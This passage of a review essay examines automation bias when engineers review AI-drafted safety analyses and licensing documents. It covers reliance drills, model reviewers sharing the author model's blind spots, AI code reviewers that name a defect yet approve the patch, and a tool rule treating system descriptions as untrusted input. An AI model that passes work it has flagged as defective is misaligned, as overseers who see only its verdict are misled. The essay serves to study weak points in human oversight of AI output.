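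A more targeted warning did work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a numerical rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the ratings came from three other language models, and different models tend to make the same mistakes, so wrong advice may still be rated green.

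### What carries over to slow review

Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that people make in seconds or minutes, but a safety engineer can spend weeks on an analysis, and a nuclear regulator can spend years on a licence. Stein sees advantages in this slower pace: reviewers have time to reason, several people examine the work in turn, and having to justify a decision in writing makes them engage with the evidence. The last advantage is lost if the model also writes the justification.

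Haste does not explain several of the findings above. The students who inspected requirements had no time limit, and the developers who started from GPT-4's draft spent as long on their reviews as the others but still concentrated on the lines it had flagged. An editorial that Stein cites points out that the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were not under the usual time pressure of clinical work when they followed bad advice. More time is therefore unlikely to remove the problem unless reviewers use it to look for what the draft lacks.

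The effects may be smaller or larger when engineers review a model's suggestions. Unlike a doctor choosing one diagnosis, an engineer can accept a suggested hazard without giving up an earlier answer, and can check it against the design first. But the advice in the medical experiments was wrong for 30% of the mammograms after the first ten and for half the cases in the two trials with ChatGPT. If errors in a good model's draft are rarer, reviewers may be less alert to them.

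Stein argues that slow review also brings risks. One is what Stein calls habituation, in which reviewers who find over months that a tool is usually right may stop checking the underlying evidence and assume there is no problem when the tool doesn't flag one. When documents are large, reviewers are tempted to leave the search for gaps to the tool, and people who no longer do an analysis by hand can lose the skill they need to judge one. A tool that is 95% accurate may therefore do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of time. An unreliable tool poses less of this risk because an organisation would soon stop using it.

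Stein presents this as a warning about work that is only beginning, and the supporting evidence comes mainly from aviation and medicine. The experiments in this section lasted only one or a few sessions, so they could not show a decline over months. Reviewers could become habituated even on a team that writes only two HARAs a year, because a single HARA can contain hundreds of rows. Dratsch and colleagues considered ten correct suggestions enough to establish their tool's credibility, and a reviewer could easily meet ten correct rows early in a review. Putting the most dangerous rows first, while the reviewer is still sceptical, would add no work and is worth testing.

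Stein uses the US Patriot missile system as an example of how an organisation can create habits. In 2003, its operators shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system had misclassified them, and three people died. The operators had only moments to decide, but their training, developed over years, had taught them to trust the system. An engineering department that praises fast approvals and questions every objection could also teach its reviewers to trust a machine, even without an emergency.

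### Controls without a test so far

Stein recommends several controls against these slower risks. For the conclusions that matter most to safety, a qualified person should form a first assessment before seeing the AI's. The tool should show its assumptions and link each finding to its source documents. Staff should regularly do part of the work without AI to keep their skills. Managers should record how often reviewers change or reject the AI's output, and should occasionally insert errors without telling reviewers, to see how many they find.

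Experiments in other fields support having reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion, but nobody has tested the other practices in safety review. Some of the metrics are also ambiguous. Stein suggests that a falling rate of changes may be an early sign of automation bias, but it may equally mean that the model has improved. Deliberately inserting errors can distinguish the two, because a better model would not explain why reviewers miss them.

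*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) describes drills in which an organisation secretly makes an AI tool's advice worse and checks whether the user notices. The organisation first chooses a mistake that is neither obvious nor trivial, then assesses what could go wrong if the user follows it. After the drill, it repairs any harm, tells the user what happened and, if necessary, offers training or changes the process. Hunter and colleagues compare the drills with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. For some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

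Under their definition, people over-rely on the AI only if they follow it on a problem they would have solved better alone, so accepting a wrong answer is not enough. An engineer who misses a planted error involving a subtle timing hazard may have missed it without the AI too. A drill therefore needs a baseline from engineers who work without the AI's draft.

Drills are safer in software design than in a hospital because the work is slower. A coordinator can plant a wrong severity rating on Monday, see on Friday whether the reviewer has corrected it, and restore the right value before anyone signs. Deleting a known hazard would test whether the reviewer notices omissions. Someone might forget to reverse a change, so the coordinator must keep the original draft and a list of the planted errors where the reviewer can't see them. Hunter and colleagues also expect drills to lead some people to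 become anxious, distrust good advice or switch to a tool that the company doesn't monitor.

According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them that failures are possible, although neither removes it. This is consistent with Serafini and colleagues' experiment, in which warnings failed. Stein's finding suggests that a drill could train reviewers as well as measure them.

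A small drill can't reliably detect a decline in a reviewer's performance, however. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of planted errors but only 60% once habituated, and the company plants ten errors each quarter. If four or more misses raise an alarm, there will be a false alarm in 12% of quarters while the reviewer is still at 80%, and a fall to 60% will go undetected in 38% of quarters. With 40 planted errors and an alarm at 12 or more misses, both figures drop below 10%. Few engineers review enough machine-written analyses in a quarter to meet 40 planted errors without becoming suspicious, so most companies would have to pool results from several reviewers. They could then detect a decline across the team, but couldn't tell which reviewers were catching fewer errors.

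## Tests of models as reviewers of safety work

A company with too few reviewers could use a second model to check the first model's output. This would save engineers time if the second model found most of the errors, raised few false alarms and did not overlook the same things as the first. Most tests so far have covered requirements, safety cases and code rather than hazard lists.

### From too few findings to too many

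Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?*, repeated an experiment in which computer science students had searched requirements documents for defects, this time using GPT-4-Turbo instead of students. Like the students, the model received all the material at once. It reported few defects, and changing the prompt or the reading technique made little difference. Its findings rarely matched the sample solution, and Seifert and colleagues considered few of them useful. A finding outside the sample solution may still be a real defect, because the solution may be incomplete. Broccia and colleagues point out that the comparison with the students is also loose, because the researchers had to adapt the material for the model.

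GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, and newer models report far more defects. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), four people and two AI models looked for usability defects in software. The people found an average of 25 defects each, and the models averaged 73. About 18% of the models' reports were false alarms, compared with 8% of the people's, partly because the models made assumptions that nobody could verify from the screenshots.

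False alarms are also the main problem in recent tests on requirements. *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) reports that a model found over 98% of defective requirements, but only about 55% of those it flagged were defective. For every 100 real defects, an engineer would receive 98 correct warnings and about 80 false ones. When the researchers gave the model 12 human-validated examples and had it reason step by step, false warnings fell to about 42 per 100 real defects, and the model still found 97% of the defects.

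The number of false alarms can also change from run to run. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed requirements 100 times and wrongly flagged between 8% and 21% of the sound ones. In a document with 180 sound requirements, that would mean 14 to 38 false alarms per run.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models as reviewers of chip designs. Twelve models together flagged 96% of the faulty designs, but the models also routinely rejected correct ones. In about 6% of their correct rejections, they did not give a sound reason, so an engineer who followed the review could change something that worked.

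A strict reviewer may still be worth having. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compares eight models as reviewers, using 65 defects planted in scientific code. The three GPT models found the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes, always on the grounds that the tests were inadequate. The developers still chose one of them for the pipeline. The full set of checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but most got through when the developers removed the model reviewer. A false rejection only added another round of automated review, whereas in a safety team an engineer would have to deal with it.

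### Reviewing safety cases and requirements

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links claims to arguments and evidence. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review three safety cases, including one for an infusion pump, and one security case. The models checked whether the evidence supported the main claim, whether the diagram was well formed, whether the text was clear and complete, and whether the argument withstood criticism. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, the models produced 960 reviews.

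Without a reference list of flaws, the researchers could not calculate a detection rate, so one of them rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was. Reviews were much more informative when the prompt divided the task into steps. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged the lack of support for the claim that the pump's design mitigated overinfusion. But all four models sometimes invented things, such as diagram elements, and they did not always list every duplicate label when told to. A short conventional program could find every duplicate label and every claim without evidence, so it makes more sense to use models for questions about content.

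Those questions are also the hardest to score. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts judged model-written objections to a safety case and agreed only weakly on their quality. A single assessor's ratings are therefore uncertain.

The models disagreed as well. They scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5, and their average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.75. Their agreement on individual cases was close to chance, with a kappa between −0.16 and 0.15. Two models could both average 3 while giving poor scores to different cases, so a company could not use such an average as a pass mark. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

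Levy, Winokur and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Requirements Engineering*, compared systems engineers' judgement of requirements with ratings by ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3. The requirements described a hospital system that tracks surgical instruments. The models were fast and consistent on wording and structure, but the researchers found that experts were still essential for interpreting context, resolving ambiguity and weighing trade-offs.

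The models rated seven qualities, including whether a requirement was unambiguous, feasible and verifiable. Levy and colleagues left out correctness because assessing it means checking the requirement against the analysis behind it. That omission would matter a great deal in safety work. For example, the requirement "The AEB controller shall set the status signal to zero within 50 milliseconds of starting to brake" is clear and easy to test, but it would cause the open-throttle fault.

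### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a way to check the drafting tool as well as its drafts. The researchers applied STPA to their own STPA tool:

1. They listed the controllers, which include the language model, the automatic checks, the block on exporting reports and the engineer.
2. They asked when each controller's actions would be unsafe. For example, the tool could accept a system description that someone had altered to steer the analysis, or email a report with unresolved errors.
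3. They turned each hazard into a rule, such as treating every system description as untrusted, and linked the rule to the code that enforces it.
4. They gave the model the rules as instructions. Eight rules govern the software around the model, and another 21 govern what the model writes.

Four of the 21 rules concern collaboration with the engineer. The tool must ask about anything unclear in the system description and confirm the scope before extending the analysis. After each major part, it must ask which items to add, remove or explain further. It must also name areas where it may have missed hazards and ask the engineer for more scenarios. These questions could reduce omissions, but naming some areas may draw the engineer's attention away from others that the tool missed.

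To test the rules, the researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke faults such as invented citations. With the 21 rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

The researchers also tested whether models would derive the same rules from a description of the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight of the software rules and 18 of the other 21. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had the rules in their instructions and the researchers counted matches by searching for keywords. A weaker pair of models covered three of the eight software rules with the full instructions and six without them.

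No engineers used the tool in these experiments, and no safety engineers independently scored its analyses. The results don't show whether engineers would add hazards in response to the tool's questions or just click past them. An experiment could test this by deleting hazards and showing the tool's questions to only some of the engineers.

### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

A model that checks its own work, or a similar model's, may repeat the original mistake. Zietsman (2026) argues that this is likely when an AI reviews AI-written code without a specification. The reviewer can then judge only whether the code is internally consistent, not whether it does what people intended. If both models learned from similar data, they also tend to miss the same things.

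*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models tended to accept their own errors more readily than those of other models, although the study hid which model had written each wrong answer.

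Zietsman tested the argument in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Models reviewed each function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook errors, and Claude found all of them. In the second, the bugs broke professional conventions. Claude found three of them every time and a fourth in four runs out of five, but it never noticed that one function used the wrong method to estimate an interest rate between two known points. In an earlier attempt at this experiment, comments in the code stated the conventions, which gave the model a specification, so Zietsman removed the comments.

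In the third experiment, four models looked for less familiar mistakes. The table shows how many of the five reviews found each bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| External cause of an injury accepted as main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
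| Wrong check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity cost | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Using Codex alongside Claude would have caught no additional errors, although different companies make them. Adding Gemini would have caught the fuel error, which Claude's output justified as the official rule in all five runs. No combination of these models would have caught the error in the diagnosis rule.

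Tests based on the specifications caught all 15 bugs, but their author knew where the bugs were. The examples were also chosen to test the hypothesis, and two of the four models in the last experiment were built on Anthropic models. The results illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is. They do suggest that a different model and an outside specification solve separate problems, since using a different model makes shared errors less likely and the specification gives the reviewer a description of what the work should contain.

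Some parts of a safety analysis have a reference answer against which a model's review can be checked. *Supporting High-Level to Low-Level Requirements Coverage Reviewing* (2024) tested whether models noticed when one of the detailed requirements covering a more general requirement was removed. Even GPT-3.5 recognised the gap in 99.7% of cases. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a model to compare 89 pieces of automotive diagnostic code with their requirements. Experts confirmed all of the critical mismatches it reported and over 75% of the moderate ones, though these figures don't show how many mismatches it missed.

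A model could similarly check that every unsafe control action has a safety requirement and that the code meets it. But it has nothing to check the hazard list against, so people who know the car still have to search for missing hazards. They also have to decide whether the specification is right, because a model that checks against a wrong specification will approve the wrong design.

### Reading the comments as well as the verdict

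The reviewers described so far often rejected too much, but a model can also be too lenient. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 code patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings and could run its own tests.

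Opus at high effort did best, rejecting only 6% of the correct patches, but it still accepted 45% of the wrong ones. The instructions may partly explain this leniency, since they limited rejections to patches with an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

In many cases the model had found the defect and approved the patch anyway. Across all models and settings, the 495 reviews of wrong patches divide as follows:

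| Verdict and comments | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 205 | 41% |
| Accepted, but comments named the defect | 111 | 22% |
| Accepted, but comments named part of it | 64 | 13% |
| Accepted, and comments did not name it | 115 | 23% |

An engineer who looked only at the models' verdicts would have stopped 41% of the wrong patches, compared with 64% for one who also read the comments and acted on every defect they fully named. We don't know how much extra work this would have taken, because Shen and colleagues did not count the needless concerns raised about correct patches that the models accepted.

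Language models classified the comments, and no person validated the results. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so some of the approvals may have been reasonable.

In safety work, someone accountable should decide whether such a defect matters. A model reviewing the open-throttle fault tree might mention that the status signal could arrive late, then pass the tree on the grounds that network delays are out of scope. An engineer who sees only the pass would not learn of the missing cause. A company could prevent this by having the model list possible defects separately from its verdict and requiring an engineer to record a decision on each one.

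## What industrial pilots and surveys show about review in practice

Companies and government laboratories already use generative models on safety-related work, and some have published accounts of it. These accounts cover conditions that experiments usually leave out, such as production code, company rules and regulators, but they don't include a count of the errors that reviewers missed.

### A check that developers can run themselves

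*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO built for safety-critical C and C++ code. Its "generate" function writes new code from a specification, "edit" revises existing code, and "verify" checks code against a set of rules. Most coding agents run such a check only when the model calls for it, but AUMOVIO's developers can run "verify" on any code at any time, because a model is badly placed to judge whether its own output needs scrutiny.

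There are 94 rules for C and 137 for C++, inspired by industry standards. One rule requires a function to check that a pointer (a memory address) is valid before using it. The researchers used a simple program that searches code for certain text patterns to test how well it followed the rules. They ran the program on 822 functions, comparing models' versions with code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed. The table shows the average number of violations per function for the engineers and for two versions of one model, Qwen3-32B.

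| Code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with prompts only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Model also trained on selected AUMOVIO code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

On the C rules, the engineers did worse than every model tested, but Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models write safer code. An engineer may leave out a pointer check because another part of the program guarantees the pointer is valid, but the pattern search counts the omission as a violation. Repeating the check everywhere improves the score but uses memory and makes timing harder to analyse. The models also had all the rules in their prompts, so the test partly measures how well they followed instructions.

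Code that satisfies the patterns can still be dangerous. For example, a function could check its pointers and keep every value within bounds, yet cause the open-throttle fault.

### Nine developers, two weeks

Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant for two weeks on their own production work and then filled in a survey. The researchers did not log how often anyone used each function, so all usage figures are self-reported.

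Verify was the most used function, with four of the ten selections, but generate and edit received three each, so one different answer could have put either of them first. Developers also ran verify on human-written code, which is more informative because it suggests that they found the check useful in itself.

Six of the eight developers who answered preferred the version that relied on prompts alone. They may have been choosing speed rather than better code, because that version included models that replied in 15 to 29 seconds, while the specially trained models took 85 to 94 seconds. The fastest model, Amazon's Nova Pro, also broke the most C++ rules, so a developer who chooses by speed may have more to correct.

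The developers did not fully trust the output. Only one of the nine said that it always followed the rules, while five said that it did most of the time and one said that it never did. They rated the productivity gain at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely used it.

None of these answers shows how well the developers reviewed the code. Suppose two developers each review and accept 50 generated functions, five of which were faulty when generated. One corrected four of the five during review, and the other corrected none. Both could truthfully report that they verified code every day and remained cautious. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not record whether developers kept the generated code or how much they changed it, and they did not test whether it worked.

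A small addition to the pilot would have helped measure how often developers find faults in review. If each of the nine developers had reviewed ten functions, each with one planted fault, the researchers would have had 90 observations. With a true detection rate of 50%, their estimate would probably have been within 10 percentage points of it, provided that the developers were about equally good at finding faults.

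### Filtering code before people read it

With Verify, the developer has to start a check. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Gothenburg and the Volvo Group, propose checking all generated code before a person reviews it. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, they built a pipeline that runs basic checks on code for driver assistance and automated driving, to save reviewers effort. They used it to compare six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, on four safety-related programming tasks, and catalogued the models' most frequent faults to help reviewers.

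A filter like this changes what the reviewer sees. Suppose that 20 of 100 generated functions are faulty and the filter removes 15 of the faulty ones and no sound ones. The reviewer then receives 85 functions, five of them faulty, and may become less alert because faults are rarer. The remaining faults are also likely to be harder to find, since they passed the checks.

Even so, the filter is probably worth having. A reviewer who finds 80% of the 20 faults without it would miss four. The filter leaves only five faults, so the reviewer would have to find just one of them to do equally well. The filter therefore helps unless the reviewer's detection rate falls by more than three-quarters, from 80% to below 20%.

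Reviewers can use the catalogue to decide where to look, but those who treat it as complete may miss other faults. The six models are now old enough that current ones probably fail differently. A hazard list is also much harder to filter than code.

### What developers say they want

In 2025, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues asked many more developers, all at Microsoft, where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle (*What Should I Do?*, 2026). They grouped the answers of 860 developers into 105 task-specific guidelines, then merged these into 35 broader ones. Twelve experienced developers and five outside researchers reviewed the wording.

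A year later, another 258 developers, 217 at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer, judged whether the guidelines were clear, relevant to their work and something they wanted to adopt. Each developer rated only the guidelines for kinds of work they had recently done, plus six that apply to all work. The percentages leave out people who were unsure.

| Guideline | Relevant | Want to adopt |
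|---|---|---|
| AI backs its claims with evidence and states its assumptions | 99% | 99% |
| AI automates routine work in reviewable steps | 98% | 97% |
| AI holds consequential changes for human sign-off | 98% | 94% |
| AI delivers output in self-contained pieces that a person can review | 98% | 92% |
| AI never changes critical infrastructure or live systems on its own | 91% | 86% |
| AI never makes or finalises security- and performance-critical decisions | 91% | 84% |
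| AI never certifies the quality of its own output | 91% | 83% |
| AI labels what it has contributed | 95% | 81% |

The share of developers who wanted to adopt each of the 35 guidelines ranged from 61%, for limiting AI's role in mentoring, to 99%. Developers generally supported bans less than demands about how AI should present its work. About one in six did not want to adopt the ban on AI making security- and performance-critical decisions, although some of them may not make such decisions in their work.

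Developers also disagreed about how to enforce sign-off. One wanted "intentional human gates, enforced by actual governance tools", meaning software that blocks a change until a person approves it, rather than an instruction in a prompt. A person could still approve a change without understanding it.

The survey covers general software, and few of the developers work under safety standards. Pfizer is the only company in a regulated field. Its developers' ratings did not differ significantly from the others', but a moderate difference would be hard to detect with 41 people. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

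### Whether reviewers can keep up

Reviewing AI's work can be hard even for people who want to do it. "Humans are not going to be able to keep up", wrote one participant, who wanted better automated tests to act as gatekeepers. Another has a second model review each change before the team sees it. Choudhuri and colleagues consider it an open question whether this will be enough. One reason for doubt is that models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

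Some evidence suggests that practice falls short of these wishes. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research on software documentation in which teams often accepted text written by AI agents with little human review. Errors in documentation can also affect safety, since a hazard analysis is a document.

Other research supports the wish for small changes. Safaei Pour, Abhari and Fathi, in *Polycentric Generative‑Assurance Theory*, cite field studies in which reviewers became less accurate as the changes got larger. In a safety analysis, however, small pieces would help engineers more with catching wrong ratings than with noticing missing hazards.

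### Who signs and what goes on record

Interviews with engineers in aerospace, medical devices, rail and the car industry could show who signs machine-written analyses, how companies record the use of AI, and whether managers shorten schedules. No such study appears to have been published.

Safaei Pour and colleagues offer a weak substitute, drawn from nearly 5,000 Reddit posts and comments about programming with AI. GPT-3.5 selected about 3,000 that dealt with software assurance, and the researchers identified 12 recurring problems. Difficulty understanding AI-written code was the most common, followed by hidden debugging work and missing or superficial tests. The posts come mostly from general programmers, and people checked only about 2% of the model's classifications. Still, the most common problem is relevant here because an engineer needs to understand a suggestion before signing off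 on it.

Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging prompts, the context given to the model, the model's identity and the checker's reports. The developers in the survey disagreed about labelling AI's contributions. Some said that a label helps reviewers, while one feared that people would use it to avoid responsibility for the code. Another labels their own contributions instead, because they assume that most work now comes from AI.

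A safety record can avoid this dispute by recording authorship and approval separately. The entry for a hazard could name the model that suggested it, the engineer who accepted it and the engineer's reason. Nobody could then use the label as an excuse, because the same entry would identify who is answerable.

### Drafting safety documents for reactors

Idaho National Laboratory (2025), a US government laboratory, announced that it would use a Microsoft generative AI tool to write engineering and safety analysis reports for nuclear licence applications. People would still have to verify the reports, according to Energy Connects' *Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory use AI to accelerate nuclear licensing*.

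A separate pilot at the laboratory gives a good idea of what they have to look for. Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, used a language model to draft the safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The process has four main steps:

1. Software searches about 140 documents for passages relevant to each section of the report.
2. The model writes the section from those passages. It must cite one for every factual claim and insert a marker wherever it lacks information that the regulator's guide requires.
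3. Software flags sentences that do not resemble any of the passages, and a second model can check these.
4. Software compares the finished sections and flags values that differ, such as two figures for the reactor's power.

The system drafted all 53 sections in about 90 minutes and inserted 201 markers for missing information. The researchers then reviewed the draft. One section incorrectly listed the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium instead of low-enriched uranium. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. In six cases, the draft contained unsupported claims about systems the reactor doesn't have, because the researchers had not yet marked those systems as not applicable.

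The two fuel errors arose because the search returned guidance for other kinds of reactor. A citation to such guidance can look sound, and a sentence that closely resembles the guidance would probably pass the similarity check. To notice the wrong fuel, the reviewer has to know this reactor or compare the draft with the reactor's specifications.

The markers make some omissions visible, which is an advantage over a draft that leaves them unmarked. They work because the regulator's guide lists the topics each section must cover. A hazard that neither the guide nor the source documents mention would not get a marker.

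Mandelli and colleagues changed the search instructions, redrafted nine sections and reported that no unsupported claims remained. They did not report how many errors an independent reviewer would have found in the final draft, so their finding applies only to the errors they knew about.

### One day to write, an unknown time to review

In March 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool made by the company Everstar, had converted an existing safety analysis into part of a licence application. Gordian produced 208 pages in one day, a task that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the pages for accuracy, missing information, consistency and writing. The department describes the principle as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

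The announcement praises the document's quality, rigour and depth. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the reviewer considered it comparable to a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The tool also had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor normally runs at up to 700 °C and must never exceed 800 °C. If the draft gives 800 °C as the top of the operating range, operators who follow it could have no safety margin. Both numbers might appear in the source documents, so a reviewer who only checked that 800 °C was there could miss the mistake.

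The department intends to have AI write drafts and shift experts' work to refining and reviewing them. The benefit of this draft-then-review approach depends on how long a proper review takes. The comparison of one day with four to six weeks does not include the expert's time.

Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent over 250,000 staff hours on an earlier licence review of one reactor design, with about two million pages of documentation. At that rate of about eight pages an hour, reviewing the 208-page document would take 26 hours, or more than three working days. This is a rough estimate, because reviewers do not read every page with equal care and their hours include other work. It suggests that the tool could still save weeks, but reviewing the document properly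 would take longer than generating it.

The department also said that a recent study had highlighted AI's potential to cut both writing and regulatory review times by up to 50%. Nobody has yet measured this saving. The same figure appears in a report by Sinha Roy and colleagues, but that report proposes an evaluation of the Microsoft tool and contains no results.

The proposed evaluation is more thorough than a single expert's opinion. The tool would write a preliminary safety analysis for a facility that tests small reactors, and engineers have already written an approved analysis for the same facility. The evaluation team would check the new version's facts, units and completeness, and whether the tool gives similar results each time. Independent safety analysts who did not work on the approved version would then score the new one. Finally, Department of Energy staff would review a version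 in a different format as if it were a real submission, and the study would count as a success if that version met their criteria.

One weakness of the plan is that the team would choose the source documents for each section with help from the approved analysis and the people who wrote it. The tool would start with the right material, which a company designing a new reactor might not have. The final test would also show only whether reviewers accept the document, not how many errors they catch.

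### Critics and deadlines

AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to using generative AI in nuclear licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing documents are a means of ensuring that the people responsible for a reactor's risks understand and control them. They cite a British principle that requires operators to demonstrate this understanding through a systematic safety assessment. They also warn that even tiny mistakes in licensing can have catastrophic consequences. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI in permitting altogether.

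The argument about understanding is strongest when a model writes the first hazard analysis of a new design, since the engineers may never work through the risks themselves. It is weaker for Gordian's task, because experts had already written the analysis that the tool converted. But the confusion over safety limits shows that a conversion can still change the meaning, so the reviewer must understand both the original analysis and the new document.

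The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also expects people to check AI's outputs. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, Nicholas Buggs, a technology official at the agency, said that subject experts are present throughout and that staff are "always validating" the outputs. This describes a policy, and the experts could follow it and still overlook errors.

They may also have less time for it. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding on an application to build and operate a new reactor. A review that took 250,000 hours would need about 93 full-time staff to meet that deadline, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year. The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, says AI now shortens the agency's reviews by months (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing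 review times, official says*).

A shorter review may be just as thorough if AI takes over clerical work, or less thorough if experts do less of their own searching. The NRC could test this by giving an old application with known problems to some reviewers with the AI tools and to others without them.
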